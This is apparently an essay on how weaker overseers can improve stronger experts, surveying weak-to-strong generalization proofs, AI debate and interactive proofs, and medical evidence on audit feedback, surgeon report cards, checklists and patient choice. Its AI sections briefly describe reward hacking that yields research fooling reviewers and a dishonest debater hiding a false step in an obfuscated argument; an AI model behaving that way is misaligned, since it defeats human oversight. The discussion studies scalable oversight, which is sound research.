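The formula also treats every question separately, but training a real model on one question can change its answers to others, which can spread a good habit or a blind spot. It assumes that training reproduces the chosen answers exactly. It also holds $q$ fixed, although $q$ may well fall as the agent improves, since the remaining mistakes will be the ones the principal finds hardest to see. The principal's tastes may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users who come to like what a model shows them. If the model trains only on their choices, whatever had an early advantage eventually crowds out everything else. If enough outside data is mixed in, the process reaches the same stable outcome wherever it began.

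### Learning from a weak teacher's answers

Instead of choosing among the agent's answers, a principal can supply her own for the agent to imitate. A strong agent may be unable to imitate her mistakes, so it could end up better than she is instead of just matching her.

Suppose four identical houses are each worth 200,000 dollars, and a careless valuer prices them at 190,000, 200,000, 210,000 and 220,000. With prices in thousands of dollars, her average squared error is 150. A student trained on her prices already knows enough to see that the houses are identical, so it has to give them all the same price. The single price that best fits hers is 205,000, which has a squared error of 25. The student's error is therefore 125 lower than the valuer's, which is exactly the average squared difference between her prices and the student's.

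Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this in general for numerical predictions scored by squared error:

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{disagreement between them}.$$

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student's possible predictions can be pictured as a flat surface that contains the truth, with the teacher's answers somewhere above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface directly below the teacher. The line from teacher to student meets the surface at a right angle, so the squared distance from teacher to truth equals the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth. If the surface is replaced by any convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the squared distance from teacher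 to truth is at least that sum. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the idea to classification, with a different measure of disagreement.

The theorem looks useful to a principal because she can measure disagreement without knowing any right answers. But it requires that the student be able to represent the truth, or very nearly. If one of the houses had a cellar that the student couldn't represent, some of the disagreement would be the student's mistake, and the principal couldn't tell that from the size of the disagreement.

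The student also keeps the valuer's average overvaluation of 5,000 dollars, although her random errors cancel out. If she had overpriced every house by 10,000 dollars, the student would have done the same.

### Where the student's advantage comes from

In the example, the student already knew that the houses were alike. Language models get such knowledge mainly from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the student's task as finding one correct direction in a space with a huge number of dimensions. A random direction in such a space is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the correct one. They show that, on hard tasks, a student that starts from a random direction fails even with perfect labels. Pretraining starts the student in roughly the right direction, and a weak supervisor's labels can then bring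 it closer to the correct one.

The supervisor's bias can limit how much the student improves. Yao and colleagues bound the student's error by a weighted average of its starting error and a final level. Longer training shifts the weight toward the final level, which contains the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$. Here $\phi$ bounds the supervisor's bias, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the task pulls the student toward the truth. Halving $\phi$ cuts this term to a quarter, but more training doesn't reduce it. In tests on hundreds of partly pretrained language models, those from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors, while later ones succeeded and then leveled off. The mathematics uses a much simpler stand-in for pretraining, so it explains the pattern but doesn't prove that real models follow it for the same reason.

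*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* explicitly treats the process as elicitation. In its setup, the student has learned in pretraining which small group of dimensions contains each skill, but not the skill's exact direction within that group. A weak teacher that specializes in one skill can then help the student find the direction. The number of examples required grows with the size of the group to the power 1.5, regardless of the size of the whole space. If the group has 100 dimensions out of 10,000, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A student without this knowledge would need at least on the order of 10,000.

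Under certain conditions, the student also keeps its other skills, which ordinary fine-tuning can damage. However, the proof assumes that the student already has the knowledge the teacher draws out, so it does not show that a weak teacher could instill knowledge the student lacks. The accuracy it guarantees is also limited and depends on the teacher's own errors.

Like pretraining, limiting the number of labels can keep a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, teacher and student are the same simple kind of statistical model, and neither is pretrained. The student can still outperform the teacher if it sees an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it can reproduce the teacher's errors. A principal who wants to improve an expert may therefore do better to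 give less instruction, even if giving more would take no effort.

### Is checking easier than doing?

A judge can improve an agent only if she picks the better answer more than half the time, including on questions she couldn't answer herself. Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation would explain how she can judge answers she couldn't have produced.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* begins with a belief most computer scientists share, that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check reasonably fast, such as large sudokus. If the two differ, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The piece also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never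 build. Employers must be able to judge work in less time than it takes to do, or promotions and firings would be essentially random.

His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A paper there typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two independent committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept one. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers with the same blind spot will also agree about the papers they get wrong, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

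Leike lists exceptions to his own claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and people who buy nutritional supplements can't tell whether they work. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If a piece of code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

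John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the argument from P and NP proves very little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows only that checking a solution is easier than finding one when checking is easy. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

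Paul Christiano replied that a principal doesn't have to judge every possible program. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one she can't understand, she can send it back. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clear to her but is wrong. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. A comment on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly objects that reward hacking would produce research that fools its reviewers.

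Christiano's better reply was that somebody else can find the fault. Reviewing an entire program for security holes is very hard because an attacker can hide one anywhere, but confirming a hole that someone has pointed out is usually easy. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the same about bugs. Christiano asked for examples of faults that are hard to recognize even after someone points them out. He had looked at some entries from a contest for deceptive code, and he thought laypeople could quickly recognize the trick once shown it.

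Wentworth thought the lack of examples meant little, since people would have trouble recognizing the examples too. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side's lawyer tries to expose the other's errors. Christiano thought researchers could still look for faults that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, particularly in software, where a working attack proves the fault is real.

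Wentworth is right that no general law makes checking work easier than doing it. But Christiano replies that the principal only needs to recognize a fault when it is shown to her, as long as someone who can find it is willing to show her.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test a much stronger party. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim.

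Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the work the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiply it by the second table, and then multiply the result by the first. If the claimed product is right, multiplying it by the same column gives the same answer. The whole check takes about 3 million multiplications. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and passes five checks, each with a new random column, at most one time in 32. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it did the work, but she must choose the columns after the prover has given its answer.

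Few tasks have such a convenient test. Debate instead uses a second agent to find the fault. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who decides which has won.

Suppose Alice claims a ledger of 1,024 entries adds up to 50,000 dollars, and Bob says it doesn't. The judge has no time to add up the entries. She asks Alice for the totals of the first and second halves, which must add up to 50,000. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single entry, and the judge looks it up. If Alice's total is right, she can give true figures throughout, so Bob will never find a false one.

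In theory, debate greatly extends what the judge can decide. If the judge is a fast algorithm working alone, she can solve problems in P. If one agent gives her an answer with evidence she can check, she can handle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the debate, which grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

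The original theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could require impossible amounts of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives procedures in which the debater with the correct answer can expect to do better even when limited to a feasible amount of computing. Experiments have begun to test whether debate helps real judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that whether it helps depends on the judge.

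### Arguments nobody can untangle

Bob wins the ledger debate because he can add up each half himself. If he couldn't, Alice might get away with a false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, and neither debater can feasibly find the wrong one.

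The standard example is whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long, and Alice claims it has no factors. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob can run a quick statistical test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. He knows Alice is wrong but not which half of her argument to attack. If he guesses at every split, he has practically no chance of reaching a factor.

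Leike thinks this example is easy to deal with, because someone could explain the statistical test to the judge. He accepts that an agent might have a reliable intuition it can't explain, and he proposes discarding any work that depends on claims the agent can't support. This would keep out errors, but also correct answers that the principal lacks the expertise to confirm, so she would lose some of the benefit of having an expert.

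In the prover-estimator procedure, Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, instead of having to say which part is false. If Alice can't tell her false part from the true ones either, she will struggle to show that his estimates are wrong. This is meant to stop her from winning just because her argument is too complicated for anyone to find the false part.

Debate also assumes that the judge gets the final, simplest question right. In the ledger example, the judge only has to read one number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgment, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and misjudging it could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Breaking up the problem still helps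 if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether this holds for such research.

### Checkers who make mistakes

In classical interactive proofs, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a person who may make mistakes. Let $c$ be the probability that she carries out a check correctly, and $r$ the probability that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim. In the worst case, every mistake she makes lets the false claim through, so it passes one check with probability at most $1-cr$. She rejects a claim the first time it fails a check and accepts it only after it passes enough checks in a row.

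The matrix test has $r=0.5$. A perfect checker who wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a wrong product needs five checks. One who is right 95 percent of the time also needs five, but any of them could wrongly reject a correct product, so she is only guaranteed to accept a correct product at least 77 percent of the time. If she is right 80 percent of the time, she needs six checks, and the guarantee falls to 26 percent. More checks protect her from false claims but make her more likely to reject good work. Short checks may still be better than one long one, because a person who would make a mistake somewhere in a billion multiplications might get a smaller calculation right several times.

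Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference organizer who checks randomly chosen parts of a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule violates only one of 200 requirements, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict, and even a perfect checker would need 598 random checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5 percent. Checking every requirement in turn would take only 200. The matrix test does better because a single wrong entry affects the result for half of all possible columns. A weak checker therefore needs a test that is likely to reveal any fault, and much expert work has no known test of this kind.

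The guarantee also requires $c$ to hold whatever the prover says. If a prover could steer the organizer toward comparisons she tends to misread, the organizer would have the same problem as the principal who preferred the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. The organizer can follow up suspicious answers, but she must still choose some checks at random. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations with one language model questioning another, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

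## Trials of feedback, checklists and coaching for professionals

Medical researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials to test whether measuring experts' work improves it. Typically, they tell a randomly chosen group of doctors how their work compares with a standard and tell the others nothing. Nobody had such a control group for the surgeons Rose Kushner was trying to change.

### Telling doctors how they compare

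Researchers call this method audit and feedback. An auditor might count how often a family doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds, compare the figure with a guideline or with other doctors' figures, and send the doctor the result. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 trials of the method for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Physicians received the feedback in 81 percent of the trials, and most trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests.

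In 177 of the trials, the reviewers could compare professionals who got feedback with others who didn't. Feedback increased the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors would otherwise have followed a guideline with 60 of every 100 patients, an increase of this size would bring the number to about 66.

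That average gives more weight to larger trials. The median improvement was only 2.7 points. About a quarter of the measured practices improved by 8.6 points or more, and about a quarter didn't improve at all or got worse. The reviewers judged 39 percent of the trials to be at high risk of bias. More than half of the groups they examined also received some teaching, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback alone.

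Feedback worked better when doctors had more room to improve, when it covered their own patients instead of a whole team's, when it compared them with top performers, and when it came with a specific plan of action. Comparing doctors with their peers' average made no clear difference. Feedback also worked better when it involved a local colleague the doctor already knew, and when it included some discussion as well as a written report. Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, so they are less reliable than the main result. For example, trials that repeated the feedback found smaller effects, but this may be because organizers repeat feedback mainly where a habit is hard to change.

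A doctor who learns that she prescribes twice as many antibiotics as her best colleagues already knows how to write fewer prescriptions. This kind of feedback is therefore closer to elicitation than to teaching. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, write that research tries to discover the right thing to do, while an audit checks whether people are doing it. In an early example they give from 1956, the epidemiologist Paul Lembcke compared surgeons who performed major pelvic operations at one hospital. After seeing the figures, the surgeons performed fewer operations that Lembcke's criteria counted as unjustified.

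Almost anyone can count prescriptions, but using the counts to improve prescribing requires knowing which prescriptions are wrong. In most of these trials, that knowledge came from the medical profession. The trials therefore show that experts respond to measurement, but not that a layperson could have chosen what to measure.

### What report cards told heart surgeons

A heart surgeon knows how many of her patients die. She doesn't know how many would have died if an average surgeon had operated on them. In the 1990s a Pennsylvania state agency could estimate this because it had records from every hospital that performed bypass surgery. It used each patient's age and illnesses to estimate the risk of death, and then calculated

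$$\text{adjusted death rate}=\frac{\text{surgeon's actual death rate}}{\text{expected death rate for her patients}}\times\text{statewide death rate}.$$

Suppose 3 percent of bypass patients die statewide, and a surgeon who also loses 3 percent thinks she is average. If her patients were healthy enough that only 2 percent were expected to die, her risk-adjusted rate is 4.5 percent. She learns from it that her cases were easier than she realized and that she did worse with them than an average surgeon would have.

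Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used the gap between a surgeon's adjusted and actual death rates to measure how much she learned from her report card. A surgeon whose two rates were equal learned little, whether her results were good or bad. He divided the surgeons into five groups by the size and direction of the gap, and compared the changes in their adjusted death rates between 1994–95 and 2000. The first widely available report card came out in May 1998.

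Surgeons might also have improved because they feared losing patients. Kolstad separated the two motives in several steps:

1. He checked whether surgeons who learned more also gained or lost more patients. They didn't, so this kind of news was largely unrelated to demand.
2. He estimated how patients chose surgeons before and after the report card, taking into account travel distance, surgeons' results and the influence of the referring cardiologist.
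3. He used these estimates to predict how many patients each surgeon would gain or lose because of the report card. This depended partly on how many good competitors were nearby.
4. He estimated how much of each surgeon's improvement went with the news and how much with the predicted change in patients.

The financial stakes were fairly large. Surgeons who stood to lose patients could expect to lose 1.3 per quarter on average, and those who stood to gain could expect 2.5 more, compared with a typical workload of 30. Each extra operation earned the surgeon and hospital a combined profit of about $6,900.

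According to the model, the statewide death rate would have fallen by 0.07 percentage points without report cards. The profit motive lowered it by a further 0.12 points, but the response to news lowered it by another 0.45, almost four times as much. Since the average adjusted rate began at 3.42 percent, the response to news prevented about one death in eight.

The ratio of four is less certain than the general finding, since it was three in an earlier draft, *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (2010). Chance also complicates the comparison, because a surgeon who has an unlucky year will probably do better the next year regardless of feedback. Surgeons who got the worst news improved by about 2.5 points more than those who got none, but this difference fell to about 0.6 when Kolstad adjusted for their initial performance. The adjustment may also have removed some real improvement.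 Kolstad had no comparison state and could follow only surgeons who were still operating in 2000.

He calls the surgeons' response to news intrinsic, but he uses the word for every motive other than money. Some surgeons may have wanted to operate better, and others may have disliked looking bad in a public document. Improvement driven by embarrassment might not last once the state stopped publishing. The study can't show whether it would, since surgeons in 2000 could expect more report cards.

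Even so, this is one of the best examples of a less expert party improving experts. The agency's staff couldn't perform a bypass and didn't tell anyone how to do it better. Kolstad describes a New York hospital that already reviewed its own cases carefully when that state began publishing results. The hospital learned from its report card that its patients had been less sick than it thought, so its death rate was worse than it had seemed. Its staff then examined their cases in detail, found the problem and changed their practice, and the adjusted death rate fell.

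### Surgeons who turned away sicker patients

A surgeon can also lower her patients' death rate by refusing those who are likely to die. Suppose she operates on 80 patients with a 1 percent risk of death and 20 with a 10 percent risk. On average, 2.8 percent will die. If she turns away ten of the sicker patients, the figure falls to 2 percent, although she operates no better than before. Risk adjustment is supposed to prevent this, but it can only account for what the records contain, and a surgeon who examines a patient may notice much more than that.

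*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behavior by comparing New York and Pennsylvania with the other states, using data on elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. The study followed everyone who entered a hospital with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who has a heart attack.

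After report cards began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less sick relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital stays and costs in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. More of them had bypass surgery, but the entire increase was among the healthier ones. Among the sicker patients, heart failure readmissions rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and hospital costs also rose. Deaths in this group rose clearly in only one of two versions of the analysis.

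The same data would have made report cards look like a success if the researchers had counted only patients who had surgery. The share of those patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues think this is mainly because surgeons operated on healthier people. In one survey, 63 percent of surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards.

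Not all of the sorting was harmful. Teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sicker patients, who may have had the most to gain from a good hospital. The long-run effects could also be better, according to the study, which covers at most the first four years of public reporting.

Kolstad checked whether the surgeons he studied had improved their figures in the same way. The agency recorded some conditions, such as diabetes, that it left out of its risk adjustment. Surgeons who got the worst news did begin to see fewer patients with these conditions. But the conditions had so little effect on the risk of death that avoiding such patients could explain only about 5 percent of those surgeons' improvement.

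The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, partly because they cover different events in Pennsylvania. Dranove and colleagues date the state's first report card to November 1992, and their data end in 1994. Kolstad treats 1994–95 as the period before report cards because he found that the earlier ones had not circulated widely. He also compared surgeons with one another, so, as he acknowledges, his test would miss a change that all of them made at once. Surgeons may well have become both better at operating and more reluctant to take difficult cases.

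Later research has found a similar mix of benefits and harms. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, report modest improvements in some outcomes, along with avoidance of high-risk patients and less willingness to try new techniques. The paper is a narrative review, so it doesn't estimate how the benefits compare with the harms.

Private feedback might reduce the temptation to game the figures. It might also keep most of the benefit of publishing results if surgeons respond mainly to learning how they are doing. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a survey in which 90 percent of heart and chest surgeons favored collecting individual results but not publishing them. Surgeons have an obvious interest in keeping their results private, but Kolstad's findings give some support to doing so.

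Even when feedback is private, professionals may neglect work it doesn't measure. Ivers and Foy warn that this "tunnel vision" can draw attention away from more important work. They also describe reforms in the 1990s at the Veterans Health Administration, a large American public health system. Within five years, its patients were getting better care than a national sample on many measures, and the difference was greatest where the system had monitored performance. This could mean that monitoring works, but it could also mean that staff had moved effort from unmonitored work to monitored work.

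### Checklists in the operating room

A checklist lets someone with less skill notice a surgeon's mistake before it does harm. A team including the surgeon Atul Gawande drew up a 19-item checklist from surgical safety guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued in 2008. The operating team goes through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, for example, everyone confirms the patient's name and the site of the operation, and checks that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. At the last pause, a nurse confirms that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

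*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported the first results for the checklist, comparing 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent.

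However, every hospital used the checklist in the second period, so there was no control group. The staff knew about the study, and people often work more carefully when watched. The researchers had also told each hospital's investigator where its care was falling short, so the checklist came with some audit and feedback.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The estimate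 for deaths is compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but not with the near halving found in the earlier study.

Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but the ministry may have been measuring the wrong thing, because a completed form doesn't show that anyone stopped to listen. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39 percent of operations. Patients died less often when the staff had completed it, but this is weak evidence that the checklist saved them, because staff may skip it in emergencies.

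Other studies have found mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found no consistent improvement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a Scottish study of more than five million patients, in which the checklist was associated with a 37 percent relative fall in surgical deaths. Deaths among other patients showed no similar trend, but the checklist was only one part of a national safety program. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Checklists probably help when teams use them seriously, but a principal who can only demand the paperwork shouldn't expect much improvement.

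Using a checklist, a nurse who could not perform the operation can see that nobody has given the antibiotics and get the team to give them immediately. But the checklist covers only the simple steps that experts had already identified.

### Consultants and coaches

The best evidence on whether the effects of outside advice last comes from factories. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Consultants from an international firm spent a month diagnosing problems at 14 plants and four months helping managers fix them. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. The consultants promoted 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year.

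Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants about nine years after the experiment began and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. They still used many more of the practices than the control plants did, and their firms had introduced many of the practices in other plants. The improvement was durable but partial, and it depended on particular people staying.

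Although the consultants didn't need to weave better than the weavers or know the local cloth trade better than the owners, they did know more than the owners about the practices they were introducing.

Coaches are usually better at the work than the people they coach. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies in which a coach observed teachers and discussed their lessons with them. Coaching raised the quality of teaching by about half a standard deviation and pupils' test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, with smaller effects in larger programs. *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an American experiment that paired weaker teachers with stronger ones at the same school. The weaker teachers' pupils scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those in control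 classrooms, and the gain persisted the following year. Because the coaches were chosen as the better teachers, the experiment is little evidence of what a weaker teacher could do for a stronger one.

The evidence for surgeons is thinner. *Comprehensive Surgical Coaching Enhances Surgical Skill in the Operating Room* (Bonrath, Dedy and colleagues, 2015) found that coached surgical trainees operated with more skill and fewer errors than those who had conventional training. The trial was small, and it has the same limitation, since the trainees were learning from experts.

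Coaching can change what people do without changing the results. In *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) tested a childbirth checklist at 120 health facilities. Coaches visited half of the facilities for eight months. Two months into the program, birth attendants at those facilities carried out 73 percent of the recommended practices, compared with 42 percent at the others. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62 and 44 percent, so more than half of the difference remained. But about 15 percent of births in both groups ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother, so measuring only the practices would have misled a principal about whether the program improved outcomes.

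### Whose expertise did the correcting?

A lay principal has to find the fault in an expert's work to correct the expert, but can commission a measurement just by deciding that somebody will measure the work and who will see the results. Nearly all the evidence from these trials is about commissioned measurement, and medical or management experts usually decided what counted as good work.

A principal with authority over many experts can still contribute by commissioning a measurement that compares them, even if she knows less about the work than any of them. Pennsylvania could collect every hospital's records, and surgeons learned something from this that even the best of them couldn't have worked out alone.

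The principal may also be able to help decide what to measure. Ivers and Foy point out that an audit can cover only what people can measure objectively, which may not be what matters most to patients. They describe a Dutch program that sets its indicators each year with scientific associations, hospital organizations and patients. None of the trials here compared standards written by laypeople with standards written by experts, so they can't show how much expertise choosing what to measure requires.

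A principal who commissions a measurement also has to trust whoever carries it out. She probably understands the statistics behind a surgeon's adjusted death rate no better than she understands the surgery, but the statistics are easier to test. If the model gives a large group of patients a 5 percent risk of death, about 5 in 100 of them should die when average surgeons operate, and anyone can count deaths. But a model could pass this test while surgeons were turning away their riskiest patients, because the records cover only patients who had operations.

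## How patients and citizens oversee the professionals who serve them

Unlike a state agency, a patient usually can't have her surgeon's performance measured. But she can go to another hospital or question what the doctor proposes, and people who use the same clinic can try to pressure it together.

### Letting patients choose a hospital

Until 2006, most patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) went to hospitals that had contracts with their local health authority. These contracts mostly followed historical travel patterns. From January 2006, according to The King's Fund's *Patient choice*, patients who needed a specialist could choose among four or five providers, and from April 2008 they could choose any eligible provider in England. Treatment remained free, and doctors earned the same wherever they referred a patient.

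In *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, Gaynor, Propper and Seiler estimated how much weight heart bypass patients over 60 gave to a hospital's distance, waiting time and death rate before and after the reform. Patients still traveled about 35 kilometers on average after the reform, but a hospital's death rate had much more influence on where they went. Demand at the average hospital became five times more responsive to quality, and some hospitals gained or lost as much as 15 percent of their patients. Sicker and poorer patients changed their behavior the most, although critics had expected them to benefit least. Patients could ask their doctors for advice, so many of these choices probably drew on another expert's knowledge.

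The reform saved about three lives a year among these patients, a 3 percent fall in the death rate. The rate could have fallen because patients moved to hospitals that were already better, or because hospitals improved to attract them. Only the second would mean that the agent improved.

Gaynor and colleagues are inconsistent about the source of the gain. In their summary, they attribute the three lives saved to changes in hospitals' behavior. The abstract of the full article, *Free to choose?* (2016), attributes a "modest reduction in mortality" to patients' greater responsiveness to quality and mentions separate evidence that hospitals improved. It is unclear how many of the three lives to attribute to each cause. The total is small in any case. Figures in the article's appendix imply that the average hospital's death rate fell from about 1.4 percent before the reform to 1.1 percent after,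 a drop of nearly a fifth. Gaynor and colleagues attribute a 3 percent drop to the reform, about a sixth of the total decline.

Heart attack patients provide better evidence that care itself changed. They rarely choose their hospital, because an ambulance usually takes them to one nearby. After the reform, according to a research summary by the American Economic Association, their survival rate was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found fewer deaths and shorter stays, at no greater cost, where competition was more feasible. If patients who didn't choose also benefited, hospitals had probably improved their care. But hospitals with many competitors are mostly in cities, and urban hospitals may have been improving for other reasons.

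Choosing a hospital by its death rate is also hard because so few patients die. The appendix covers 32,714 bypass patients, or about 115 per hospital per quarter, of whom typically only one or two died. A single extra death would raise a hospital's quarterly rate by almost a percentage point. Luck alone would give hospitals' rates a standard deviation of about one point, and the actual standard deviation was no more than 1.1 points in six of the ten quarters. A patient who picked the hospital with the lowest recent rate would often have picked one that had just been lucky. Patients may have done better by relying on a hospital's longer record or on their doctor's opinion of it.

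### Asking the doctor a question

A patient can try to correct a doctor's decision without changing doctors. Currie, Lin and Zhang tested this in China with pairs of simulated patients. Both patients in a pair visited the same physician and described the same flu-like symptoms, but only one asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate.

*Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse* reports that physicians prescribed antibiotics less often to the patient who asked the question, and that this patient's drugs cost less. Physicians also told the informed patient more about possible side effects, but the interaction was otherwise worse. A patient who challenges a doctor may therefore get better treatment but have a less pleasant visit.

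The informed patient knew far less medicine than the physician. She only had to show that she knew one relevant fact, which the physician presumably knew too, so the result is a case of elicitation. The physician may have been prescribing antibiotics because they were profitable or because he thought patients wanted them, and her question gave him a reason to stop.

However, the researchers had made sure the patient's hint was correct. A patient who wrongly believes that antibiotics cure flu can also hint that she wants them, and a doctor who is eager to please, like Prendergast's yes-men, may prescribe them.

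It also wasn't designed to detect lasting improvement. If one question had permanently changed a physician's habits, a later patient who said nothing would have benefited too, and the difference between the two patients would have been smaller.

### When the patient is also a doctor

Comparing the care doctors receive with other patients' care gives some idea of how much patients would gain if they knew nearly as much as the people treating them. In a 1993 Swiss survey, doctors reported having had seven kinds of major operation a third less often than other people. But doctors may also be healthier, or less willing to take time off work.

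Johnson and Rehavi (2016) made a more careful comparison in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, using births in California and Texas. Childbirth suits the comparison because every pregnant woman needs care, and obstetricians often have some discretion over whether to perform a cesarean section. Most American obstetricians at the time earned a few hundred dollars more for a cesarean than for a vaginal birth. A woman in labor can't easily get a second opinion, but a patient who is a doctor may be able to judge for herself whether she needs surgery.

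The California data covered first births from 1996 to 2005, including 3,286 to mothers who were physicians. Johnson and Rehavi compared these with other births in which at least one parent had a college degree, adjusting for age, income, medical risks and many other factors. Where obstetricians earned more for surgery, physician mothers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a cesarean than the other mothers, whose rate was 29 percent. The entire difference came from operations that began after labor had started, and there was none in scheduled cesareans, for which the medical guidelines are clearer.

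Some California hospitals had the opposite incentive. They belonged to a health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that ran its own hospitals and paid most of its doctors a salary. Surgery cost the organization money, and its doctors could earn extra if their group stayed under budget. Among mothers who were not physicians, the cesarean rate was 4.9 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere, but among physicians it was about the same in both. In HMO hospitals, physicians therefore had a higher cesarean rate than other mothers. This estimate rests on only 520 births to physicians in HMO hospitals, so it could be wrong by about four points in either direction.

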